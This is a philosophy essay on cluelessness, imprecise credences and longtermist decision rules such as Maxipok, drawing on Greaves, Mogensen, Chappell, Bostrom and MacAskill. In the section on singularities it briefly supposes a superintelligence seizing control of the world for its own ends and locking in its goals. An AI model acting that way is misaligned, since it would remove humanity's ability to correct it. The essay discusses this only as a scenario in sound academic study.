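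The calculation above also assumes that the unforeseen effects average out to zero. If they instead did an average of 20 units of harm per act, 40,000 acts would have about a 98% chance of doing more harm than good. Records of past acts could show harm that appears within a few decades, but not harm that takes a thousand years. Repeating an act therefore helps when its unforeseen effects are random but adds to any systematic harm, and some of the effects that a donor ignores do seem to be systematic.

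### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls this second kind of ignorance complex cluelessness. We have specific reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better, other specific reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated nets. In her lecture slides, she supposes that every $3,000 saves the life of a child under five. If the child gains 60 years of healthy life, each year costs $50, which is very cheap. The standard calculation counts this benefit and leaves out almost everything else.

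It leaves out, among other things, the effect on population, and researchers disagree even about the direction of that effect. Saving a child adds a person, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Mogensen (2019) reports in *Maximal cluelessness* that many studies find that lower child mortality reduces births enough to offset its effect on population. Other studies find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so it is hard to draw a firm conclusion.

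Suppose we knew whether the population would grow or shrink. A larger population would put more strain on the natural world, but it might also produce more inventions, because there would be more people to think of them. If people with good lives add value just by existing, that is another reason to want more of them. When outsiders pay for health services, governments may also become less inclined to provide good ones, and citizens less inclined to demand them. Finally, changes in wealth and technology could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Greaves thinks these effects together are almost certain to be larger than the 60 years of life, but that we don't know whether they are good or bad, even in expectation.

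The mirror-image reasoning does not help here. Arguments that the world has too many people concern resources and habitats, while arguments that it has too few concern innovation and the value of extra lives. Swapping the acts does not turn one set into the other. An inconclusive debate also doesn't oblige anyone to set the probability at exactly one half. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

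Greaves herself raises a doubt in the opposite direction. People choosing a degree course or deciding whether to give up caffeine have reasons on both sides and no agreed method of weighing them, as do governments considering going to war. Yet most of us learn to live with some arbitrariness in such decisions, and we would think that someone who froze every time had a problem. Greaves suggests that either donors worry too much about their charities or the three conditions don't explain their worry.

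### When a probability is a range

Greaves explores the idea that evidence of this kind calls for an imprecise credence, a degree of belief given by a range of probabilities instead of one number. More exactly, a set of probability functions represents the agent's beliefs. Each function assigns precise probabilities to everything, and the set contains all the functions that the agent's evidence gives her no reason to choose between.

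Suppose that act A saves 10 more lives now than act B. In the long run, choosing A over B will either save another million lives or cost a million. The agent's credence that it will save them is the range from 0.4 to 0.6. For any single probability p in the range,

EV(A) − EV(B) = 10 + (2p − 1) × 1,000,000

At p = 0.4 the difference is 10 − 200,000 = −199,990. At p = 0.6 it is 10 + 200,000 = +200,010. A has the higher expected value at some of her probabilities and B at others, so she cannot rank them by expected value.

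This is different from finding that the acts are equally good, because then one more life saved by A would break the tie. Here, A would have to save more than 200,000 extra lives now before every probability in her range favoured it. Even with a narrower range of probabilities, from 0.49 to 0.51, the difference runs from −19,990 to +20,010. A comes out ahead at every probability only if the whole range lies above 0.499995.

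The agent still has to choose. Under the maximality rule, an act is permissible unless some other available act has a higher expected value on every probability function in her set. This rule permits both A and B. Greaves thinks it poorly explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, since a person choosing between two equally good options should just pick one and would feel no anguish. Greaves finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate whether A is permissible. The agent wants to do what is permissible, but there is no settled fact about whether A is.

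A more pessimistic rule chooses the act whose lowest expected value is highest. If we set B's value at zero for every p, the rule chooses B, because A's lowest expected value is −199,990. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. The rule can also require an agent to pay to avoid free information in cases where the maximality rule would let her accept it.

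The maximality rule also has an awkward consequence, which Adam Elga showed in 2010 with a pair of bets. Suppose your credence in some claim runs from 0.2 to 0.8. One bet pays you $15 if the claim is false and loses you $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. You know in advance that you will be offered both, one after the other. Accepting both guarantees you $5. But each bet has an expected value of anything from −$5 to +$10, so the rule lets you decline the first and then the second, giving up the guaranteed $5. Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback, but he knows of no rule that is better overall.

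### Malaria nets or Batkid?

Mogensen asks what follows for a donor choosing between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to children with critical illnesses, at an average cost of about $7,500. In 2013 it let Miles Scott, who had just finished treatment for leukaemia, be "Batkid" for a day, and thousands of people lined the streets of San Francisco to watch. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Peter Singer says effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, know that saving a life is better than making a wish come true.

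Mogensen doesn't dispute the estimates, but he argues that a donor whose only aim is to do the most good need not prefer the malaria charity. On any reasonable probability function, almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects. A change of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point in the chance of extinction could outweigh everything in GiveWell's calculation. He thinks our evidence about such changes is so ambiguous that at least one probability function in a reasonable donor's set will give Make-A-Wish the higher expected value. The maximality rule then permits her to give to either charity, and she has no more reason to prefer one than the other.

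The result could change if she considers other charities. Suppose one of her probability functions favours Make-A-Wish because it assigns a high probability to harmful population growth after nets are distributed. The same function would probably rate a good family-planning programme above both charities. A stricter rule permits an act only if it is best according to at least one function. If every function that favours Make-A-Wish over the nets favours some third charity even more, the stricter rule excludes Make-A-Wish. The maximality rule excludes it only if a single rival beats it on every function. Mogensen isn't sure that suitable rivals exist, because many programmes that once seemed sensible had no effect or made things worse.

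He admits that the argument has weak points. There is no accepted theory of how wide a range of probabilities a given body of evidence calls for, so he relies on the intuition that the range here must be wide. He claims only that the maximality rule is too plausible to rule out. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists are right about which charities to support, but he lacks a decision theory that would support their conclusions without understating how uncertain we are about the long run.

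### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Unawareness means never having conceived of some of the possible outcomes, as Newton never conceived of a photon in two places at once. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that unawareness deepens the problem of cluelessness for anyone who wants to do the most good impartially. We have probably failed to think of some of the outcomes that matter most, so we have not assigned them even an imprecise probability.

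Greaves and William MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. She might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. She would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific and industrial revolutions, which may have mattered far more. Greaves and MacAskill do not think this undermines decisions about the long run, because failing to think of a possibility is like any other lack of information, and a person can act rationally on the information she has. She can also add "something I haven't thought of" to her list of possibilities and give it a probability and a value.

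It is hard to see where the value would come from. Suppose she gives this item a probability of 1% and thinks that, if it occurs, the difference in value between A and B could be anything from −100,000 to +100,000 lives. The item then contributes between −1,000 and +1,000 lives to the comparison, a range wide enough to far outweigh the 10 lives that A saves now. She might try to narrow the range by looking at how similar decisions turned out in the past. This could work well for a new drug, but there is hardly any record of effects over thousands of years.

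Can she assume that the unknown good and bad outcomes cancel in expectation? DiGiovanni argues that she cannot, because the possibilities that people happen to think of are not a random sample of all the possibilities. New technologies may have had more unforeseen harms than unforeseen benefits, which would be a reason to expect bad surprises from acting. On the other hand, people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, in which case their lists already contain too many objections. Here again there are reasons on both sides, with no clear way to weigh them. (Some longtermists think that work against existential risk is an exception, but DiGiovanni disagrees.)

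### Does the ordinary advice survive?

A traditional Bayesian would reject imprecise credences. She thinks a rational agent has a precise probability for every claim, even if the agent has to settle on it by whatever means she can. Expected value then ranks the agent's options in the usual way. Two people with the same evidence might settle on different numbers and so rank the charities differently, but neither would lack guidance. Greaves allows that this view may be correct. Mogensen calls it naive, because he doubts that any single number can fairly summarise such evidence. In *Should you go with your best guess*, DiGiovanni argues against the claim that rationality requires determinate beliefs. If it doesn't, we may have no reason to call most interventions good, bad or exactly neutral for the far future in expectation.

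A milder view is that precise credences are permitted but not required. An agent who finds suspended judgement useless could then adopt her best guess without being irrational, and another could decline to.

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) offers an explanation of our discomfort that doesn't need ranges. A credence is fragile if a little more evidence or thought could change it a lot. Most people's credence that a fair coin will land heads is 0.5 and will stay there however long they think about it. Their credence that a larger population would be good for the long-run future might also be 0.5, but it could easily be 0.4 or 0.6 by next month.

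Fragile credences make research valuable. In the case of acts A and B, suppose the agent's credence is exactly 0.5, so A is better by 10 lives, and a study would move her credence to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. At 0.6 she would choose A, which would then be better by 200,010 lives, and at 0.4 she would choose B. Waiting for the study is therefore better than choosing B now by 100,005 lives on average, while choosing A now is better than choosing B by only 10. She should wait even if waiting has considerable disadvantages. If no such study is possible, she can only act on her best guess.

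With a precise credence she can always rank the acts, but the ranking rarely depends on the lives saved now. If her credence is 0.51, A is better by an expected 20,010 lives, only 10 of which are lives saved now. If it is 0.49, B is better by 19,990. If she counted only the lives saved now, she would choose A in both cases. By her own estimate, that choice would be wrong at 0.49, and it would be right at 0.51 almost entirely because of effects she ignored. The lives saved now outweigh the expected long-run difference only if her credence is within five millionths of one half. Precise credences give utilitarians the guidance they are accused of lacking, but don't justify ignoring the long run.

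The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell does want to justify the ordinary verdict. He thinks that saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and that we should keep that estimate, despite any hidden stakes, until someone gives a reason to change it. A critic who says the child might be the ancestor of a future Hitler has to show that this danger is greater if we save the child than if we don't. Chappell does not think this argument needs a principle of indifference, although he now considers Greaves's defence of a restricted principle the stronger reply.

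Lenman objected that, for a consequentialist, the immense hidden stakes make a reason to save one life extremely weak. Chappell replies that the strength of a consequentialist reason depends on the expected value at stake in absolute terms. One life matters just as much even if a billion others depend on the same choice in ways nobody can see. Lenman also thought it sophistical to treat total ignorance of massive consequences like knowledge that an act will have no significant ones. Chappell agrees that the two situations are very different, but he thinks the difference should show in our attitudes. When we are ignorant, we should feel much more anguish and wish much more strongly for information, but if we can't get any, we should make the same choice in both situations.

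This reasoning is convincing for simple cluelessness but less so for the malaria nets, where critics offer specific reasons to think the long-run effects are bad and others offer specific reasons to think they are good. Anyone who leaves the estimate at one life saved is in effect assuming that these reasons balance almost perfectly. When a reader raised this problem, Chappell suggested treating the hard-to-assess considerations like undiscovered empirical facts and maximising expected value over those as well. The reader replied that there are many ways to assign the probabilities and nothing to justify one over the others, which brought them back to the dispute about precise credences.

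Chappell could still say that giving up the ordinary verdict would be worse. If imprecise credences prevent us from ranking the Against Malaria Foundation above Make-A-Wish, they may also prevent us from ranking it above an imaginary charity that spreads malaria. Many people will find this absurd and conclude that the ranges are too wide or the maximality rule too permissive. But it is unclear how much weight this reaction deserves, because most of us judge the imaginary charity by the children it would make sick, and everyone in the debate already agrees about that harm.

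Finally, Chappell denies that even complete cluelessness would refute utilitarianism. Lenman assumes that an adequate moral theory must be able to guide us. In reply, Chappell imagines a box from the gods, where opening it would either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, and we have no idea which. No theory can tell us whether to open it, but we should still care enormously about what happens and want to find out more before deciding.

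## Why might singularity-scale outcomes make the comparison simple?

Chappell's box is a hard case because nothing indicates whether opening it would cause the disaster or prevent it. With some acts, it seems clear which is more likely. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for the Earth, trying to deflect it would be more likely to save civilisation than to destroy it. Bostrom argues that so much depends on the survival of civilisation that a utilitarian can rank acts by how they affect its chances and ignore nearly everything else.

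### The cost of delay and the cost of risk

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could be living around other stars if humanity had already settled them. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. He also assumes that an advanced civilisation could build computers around each star that perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second. That makes 10^25 minds per star and 10^38 in the whole supercluster. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay loses 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 every second.

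Readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences can use his more cautious figure, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. A second of delay then costs over 10^13 lives, more than a thousand times the present population of the Earth. (He also cites an estimate of 10^46 lives per century, but it assumes that a civilisation could make use of all the energy now going to waste, and no known technology comes close to that.)

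On either figure, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put reducing extinction risk ahead of speed, because humanity might go extinct before it settles anything. Suppose a settled supercluster would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total value, and so would an extra percentage point of risk. Because galaxies last for several billion years, Bostrom values a percentage point at *over* 10 million years of delay. The delays we could realistically cause or prevent are years or decades long. In this example, a ten-year delay loses as much value as an extra millionth of a percentage point of risk. Bostrom says that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. That is a little too strong,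 since a change in risk smaller than a millionth of a percentage point would matter less than a ten-year delay.

The argument doesn't depend on space travel. In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for a century, there will be at least 10^7 × 10^9 = 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives.

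These numbers matter only if extra happy lives make the world better. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, so extinction is bad only because it cuts their lives short. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that extinction would take about 40 years from each of roughly six billion people. He considers this roughly as bad as world poverty or disease, so a utilitarian who holds this view would still need detailed calculations to choose between causes.

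But some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, perhaps because of a singularity or a breakthrough against ageing. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%, and even 1% could make the stakes astronomical again. A person-affecting utilitarian still could not adopt the total utilitarian's simple rule of putting safety first. They would have to balance safety against speed, because everyone who dies of old age before the breakthrough misses out.

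### Maxipok as a way of scoring positions

Maxipok is the rule that, when pursuing the impartial good, we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

Maxipok scores an act by a single quantity, the probability that we avoid existential catastrophe. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) compares this to how a computer plays chess. No program can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it searches perhaps a dozen moves ahead and then scores each position with a simple formula based on pieces, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. Economists similarly judge policies by their effects on GDP, unemployment and inequality.

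Chess formulas work because masters and machines have learned from many finished games. Nobody has observed a civilisation's full history, so the case for Maxipok has to rest on theory. Bostrom's theory is that the present human condition is only temporarily stable. As time passes, civilisation is more likely to have left it, either by going extinct or by reaching technological maturity and spreading through space. Both outcomes tend to last, so the probability of reaching the better one is a good measure of how well things are going.

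He calls Maxipok "at best, a rule of thumb" and says it will sometimes give the wrong answer. If some catastrophes would be far worse than extinction because they would fill the future with suffering, it could be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make them less likely. The rule also ignores changes that make the future only somewhat better or worse.

### Two ways to improve the future

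Some algebra shows how much these exceptions matter. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let K be the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Give catastrophe a value of zero, which is harmless if all catastrophes are equally bad, because adding a constant to every branch changes no comparison. The expected value of an act x is then Px × Kx. Compare it with a baseline b, in which the agent simply wastes the time or money:

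Gain = PxKx − PbKb

Adding and subtracting PxKb gives

Gain = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

*Beyond Existential Risk* calls the first term, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, the act's existential impact. It calls the second, which comes from changing how good survival is, the act's trajectory impact.

If no act can change K, the second term is always zero. This leaves the two-group comparison described earlier, in which the best act is the one with the highest P.

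If K is Bostrom's 10^16 future lives and Pb is 0.8, an act that raises P to 0.801 gains 0.001 × 10^16 = 10^13 lives. An ordinary benefit of 10^10 lives, more than the number of people now alive, is only a thousandth as large. An act could match that ordinary benefit by raising P by just one in a million.

An act that leaves P at 0.8 but raises K by 1% gains 0.8 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^13 lives, eight times as many as the act that raised P by 0.001. Raising K by just 0.125% would do as much good as that act. So the vast number of future lives is a reason to neglect ordinary benefits, but not changes in K, because it multiplies those too. Maxipok needs the further premise that we can't change K, or can change it only by a tiny fraction.

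If this premise is false, Maxipok can recommend harmful acts. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which small terrorist groups have acquired weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control and the loss of cultural diversity would make the future 5% worse for as long as it lasted. The existential impact is 0.01Kb and the trajectory impact is −0.05Kb, a net loss of 0.04Kb, but Maxipok still recommends the government because it reduces the risk of extinction.

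Bostrom's other exception, the future full of suffering, requires a third term. Let C be the expected value of the future if a catastrophe does occur. When C can vary, the gain becomes

(Px − Pb)(Kb − Cb) + Px(Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px)(Cx − Cb)

Suppose P is 0.8 and a catastrophe would on average be a tenth as bad as survival is good, so C is −10^15. An act that raised C to zero without changing P or K would gain 0.2 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^14 lives. Raising P by 0.001 would gain 0.001 × (10^16 + 10^15) = 1.1 × 10^13 lives, about an eighteenth as much.

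Dichotomy would deal with both exceptions. It is the claim that possible futures cluster near zero value or near one very high value, whatever we do. Maxipok follows if we can also meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe, and if differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters, even after we multiply that gap by the change in probability. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore states Maxipok with some tolerance. In the decisions that matter most for the long run, an act that achieves, say, 90% of the greatest possible overall impact must achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

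### Looking at the far future first

A more modest simplification doesn't require K to be fixed. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future (everything after about the next hundred years). If they are right, we can first discard the options that do badly for the far future, then consider the near future only when choosing among the rest.

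Suppose that no option can do more than 1 unit of good in the next century, but that some option can do 1,000 units of good after that without doing any net harm before. The best option overall is then worth at least 1,000. Anything within 10% of it is worth at least 900, of which at most 1 comes from the near future, so at least 899 must come later. (The proof leaves out options that do net harm in the near future, since these might achieve even more in the long run.)

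To show that the far-future benefits really are so much greater, Greaves and MacAskill estimate the expected number of future lives, which depends heavily on the most populous scenarios. A 50% chance of no future lives only halves the expected number. But if you had assumed ten billion lives per century for a million years, giving a 1% chance to a trillion per century for 100 million years would raise the expected number a hundredfold. Their scenarios range from 10^14 lives, if civilisation stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10^45, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10^24, but they also try 10^18 and 10^14 in case the larger figure relies too much on speculation.

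Their benchmark for near-future benefits is distributing malaria nets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table gives their estimates of what the same $100 would achieve, in future lives or the equivalent, if spent on reducing risks to civilisation.

| Use of $100 | If 10^24 future lives | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
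| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from superintelligence | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The asteroid figures have the best evidence. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, that advance warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth, and that finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion. Each $100 spent on the search would then reduce the risk of extinction by about 3 in 10^19.

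"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes at least a 0.1% chance that superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly exceed human abilities in almost every area, will cause a catastrophe this century. It also assumes that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The paper considers this very cautious, since the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers was a 5% risk, but it acknowledges that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much the spending would achieve.

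With 10^24 or 10^18 future lives, every project in the table beats malaria nets. With 10^14, the nets do hundreds of times more good than looking for asteroids and slightly more than preparing for pandemics, and only the work on superintelligence does better. So anyone who distrusts the larger population estimates has to rely on the superintelligence row, which has the weakest evidence. If the risk from superintelligence were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, then with 10^14 future lives, $100 would save an expected 0.001 lives. Greaves and MacAskill think this combination of numbers is unreasonable, though they accept that others may disagree.

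They also say that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument, whereas Bostrom says the case for settling space could survive some discounting of future goods. They are surely right if the rate is constant, since even the 1% discount considered earlier would make an endless future worth only about a hundred good years.

Even if we ignore the next hundred years, most of the comparison remains, because most of the branching and most of our ignorance come later. To reduce the number of outcomes, Greaves and MacAskill look for persistent states, which the world would take an extremely long time to leave once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, and they think survival is another, because humanity can expect to last a long time if it avoids an early end. If an act changes which persistent state the world enters, its effects last as long as the state does. An agent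 could then compare acts by how likely each one makes a few such states, instead of following every branch.

### What a singularity would contribute

For Maxipok to make the comparison tractable, five things have to be true:

- The stakes are vast. The gap in value between survival and catastrophe must be so large that ordinary benefits remain negligible even after we multiply the gap by a small change in probability.
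- Futures fall into two groups. Otherwise an act could do more good by changing K or C than by changing P.
- The effects last. Preventing extinction this century achieves much less if extinction is likely to follow in the next.
- The probabilities are not minute. If they are, the choice depends on whether a tiny chance of an enormous gain should outweigh a certain benefit.
- We can estimate what our acts do to P. We need to know whether an act raises it and, when two acts both do, which raises it more.

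The first four are premises about the world and value that together would remove the computational problem, and the last concerns evidence.

A singularity interests longtermists partly because it might satisfy several of these conditions at once. It could raise the stakes, because digital minds would survive long voyages through space more easily than people and could live in many more places around each star. Its effects could also last. Greaves and MacAskill describe a superintelligence that takes control of the world, either for its own ends or because a dictator designed it to preserve his ideology. Since it could copy itself and would not age, it might impose the same goals on civilisation for as long as civilisation exists. If AI researchers are even roughly right about the risk, the probability of catastrophe is also not minute.

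Outcomes may also fall into two groups, because a superintelligence with good goals could help people find and correct civilisation's other mistakes, while one with bad goals could prevent anyone from correcting them. The future would then depend mainly on whether the superintelligence's designers got its goals right.

The timing may also be favourable. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could be a pivot point of history, close enough that we can begin to see what will shape the future, but far enough away that it isn't obvious what to do. If so, people now alive have a chance to influence the outcome. But we have no past singularities from which to estimate an act's effect on P, so the fifth condition remains the hardest to meet.

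A singularity would also make the argument depend less on the value of creating extra people. Greaves and MacAskill note that a superintelligence might fill the stars with conscious beings whatever its goals were, if a large workforce helped to achieve them. Someone who thinks nothing is lost if future people never exist could still care a great deal about how well those beings live.

However, this last advantage is also a reason to doubt that K is fixed. The quality of life in a populous future could vary a good deal with the goals of whoever controls it. If the dictator's ideology made the future nearly worthless, its triumph would count as an existential catastrophe and lower P. If it made the future only a tenth worse, it would lower K instead, and in the example with Pb = 0.8 the loss would be eighty times the gain from raising P by 0.001. A singularity that made its results permanent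 could therefore give us lasting influence over K as well as P.

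## Do possible futures fall into only two groups?

Dichotomy is the claim that possible futures cluster near zero value or near one high value. If it is true, our acts can hardly change K, the expected value of survival. MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Against Maxipok* that Maxipok depends on Dichotomy as an unstated assumption.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, the longer paper from January 2026, defines a future's value as the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the universe. If futures fall into only two clusters, say at 0 and 100, then a future worth 40 must be very unlikely, and we must be unable to make it likely.

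Dichotomy seems wrong at first. If someone became dictator of a world regime that never fell, the value of the future would depend on what the dictator wanted, and could be anything from the worst possible to the best. Anyone who accepts Dichotomy has to explain why values in the middle of that range are so improbable.

### Would good civilisations converge on the best one?

In a comment quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve, say, 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity. An object either passes close enough to a planet to go into orbit or crash, or stays far enough away to escape.

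The end point doesn't have to be good. If cultural evolution pushed every surviving civilisation into the same mediocre arrangement, K would be lower, but we still couldn't change it.

The dictator is a problem for both versions. With no rivals, he is under no evolutionary pressure. He might find out what is morally best and not care, or refuse to listen to moral arguments because he suspects they would change what he wants. Even without a dictator, people might never find out what is best, or earlier decisions might prevent them from acting on it.

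A subtler argument for convergence relies on future wealth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. Economists call such preferences quasilinear if f levels off as x grows while g keeps rising in proportion to y. Say that f(x) = 1,000 × ln(x) and g(y) = 0.01 × y, with spending in dollars. When she already spends x dollars on herself, one more gives her about 1,000/x units of satisfaction, while a dollar spent on doing good always gives her 0.01. The two are equal at $100,000. Below that she gives nothing away, and above it she gives away every extra dollar. If she had a trillion dollars, she would spend 99.99999% of it on doing good, even though she cares so little about it that she would give nothing on an ordinary income. So if future people are rich enough, weak moral motives could direct almost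 all of their resources.

However, some selfish desires don't level off. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect as many galaxies as possible. The desire to be the richest person alive is easy to satisfy if only one person has it, but rivals who share it will compete without limit.

People can also be wrong about what is good, and might fill their galaxies with temples to a favourite god. One reader of the paper replied that people who want to do whatever is right, and aren't committed to a particular answer, would pool their evidence and eventually agree. That may be true of them, but someone who wants the temples for their own sake has no reason to stop building when the evidence about morality changes.

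### Is there a limit to how good a future can be?

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and very little animal suffering. Few of us would exchange it for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that the common-sense utopia already has a large share of the maximum possible value. If the maximum is that low, perhaps most surviving civilisations will end up close to it.

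Bounded total utilitarianism is one theory of this kind. It adds up everyone's well-being and then applies a function f that always rises but never passes a fixed limit:

V(o) = f(Σ_i v_i(o))

where v_i(o) is the well-being of person i in outcome o. The paper's example of such a function is the hyperbolic tangent, which approaches 1. Choose units so that the common-sense utopia has a total well-being of 3. Its value is then tanh(3) = 0.995. A future with half as much well-being has a value of tanh(1.5) = 0.905, so losing half the well-being costs only about 9% of the value. Multiplying the well-being by ten would add less than 0.5%.

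The ceiling has to be in a narrow range. If it is too high, surviving civilisations will be spread out below it. If it is too low, the world is already near it, and there is no enormous upside to protect.

Bounded theories also make the value of an act today depend on how well things went in ancient societies or are going on other planets, because f applies to the total. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that if the rest of the universe contains enough well-being, a bounded theory will rank our acts much as an unbounded one does, since a short enough piece of any curve is nearly straight. This objection works against only some bounded theories, because it depends on the shape of the curve. With f(w) = w/(1 + w) and a background of 1,000 units, adding two units is worth 1.998 times as much as adding one. With the hyperbolic tangent, adding two is worth only about 14% more than adding one, however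 large the background.

Suffering raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose the future will be a hell that fills the solar system, and someone offers you a machine that will either end civilisation painlessly, with probability p, or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, you should use the machine only if (1 − p) × 10 is less than 1, so p must be above 0.9. (The paper gives p below 0.1, which seems to swap the two probabilities.) Many people would insist on odds roughly that good, although hardly anyone thinks a utopia ten times larger is ten times better. So there may be a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad. In that case, some futures could have any value below zero, and Dichotomy fails.

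### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The remaining argument doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. Call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule. Suppose valorium is more than a thousand times better than almost anything else people are likely to make. If a future full of valorium is worth 100, a future full of other good things is worth less than 0.1, which is hardly better than extinction.

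*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim "the extremity of the best" and defines it precisely. The definition starts with all the ways future people might use resources, weighted by probability, and excludes harmful uses and any that are at least 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. The claim is true if the average efficiency of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average among uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best.

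A valuable future could be likely even though almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because future people won't choose an arrangement at random. General Motors makes working cars, for example, even though almost no arrangement of matter is a working car.

The evidence on how much the intensity of human experience varies is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived intensity of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. If pleasure works like this, it may not vary enough. Both findings could be true, because holding a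 newborn child might be far better than eating ice cream even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

You can also test your intuitions by comparing ten years as good as the best experiences of your life with three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so the three days are the better choice if the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times better than your own best. Most of us would at least hesitate before choosing.

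But our imaginations may mislead us. Within minutes, a predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing, and nothing can improve them as much that quickly. The selection pressure for terrible pain was therefore stronger than for rapturous joy, and minds that originated differently might be capable of much greater happiness. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about how extreme the best futures could be. That seems right, since everything we know about intense experience comes from creatures that evolved under this pressure.

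### What if different groups control different parts of the future?

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than everything else, some groups might produce it while others don't. Suppose that groups that want valorium control 30% of all resources and everyone else makes things worth a thousandth as much. If a future full of valorium is worth 100, this one is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 30.07. Other shares would give other values, from nearly zero to 100. Convergence has the same problem if only some groups converge on the best society. A single person might also divide her resources between doing good and pleasing herself.

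We might be able to influence the shares, for instance by spreading better values before anyone settles space. If the probability of avoiding catastrophe, P, is 0.8, raising the valorium groups' share from 30% to 31% gains about 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units of value. Raising P by one percentage point gains only about 0.01 × 30.07 = 0.3 units. Under maxipok, we would count the gain in P and ignore the larger gain in K.

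How resources are divided matters less if value has a low ceiling, because even the 30% share might be enough to get close to it. But if the other groups cause suffering, and that suffering can make the future worse without limit, their share matters enormously.

A reader of the paper drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that if space is divided among a vast number of groups, the differences between them will average out. Most surviving futures will then be about equally good, and nobody will be able to change the average much. This argument requires the groups to choose their values independently, as we saw with the unforeseen effects of many small acts. If the groups share an origin, anything that shaped the first settlers' values could shift every group's values in the same direction.

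### Does uncertainty support Dichotomy or undermine it?

Nobody knows whether any of these theories is true, and MacAskill and Assadi think this uncertainty is a reason to reject Dichotomy. Suppose you give 50% credence to a theory on which every future is worth 0 or 100, and 50% to a theory on which values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Your probability that the future is worth between 10 and 90 is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, which is far too high for Dichotomy to hold.

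But they also point out that a theory with high enough stakes can restore Dichotomy even if you give it less than full credence. Suppose that, on the theory with two clusters, the best futures are worth 100,000 instead of 100. The other theory's futures still range from 0 to 100, but they all fall in the bottom 0.1% of the new scale, so your probabilities form two clusters again.

Whether the stakes are higher depends on how one compares amounts of value between moral theories, and philosophers have not agreed on a method. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers five methods. One is to assume that the best possible outcome is equally far above zero on every theory. Another is to assume that a small everyday event, such as stubbing a toe, is equally bad on every theory.

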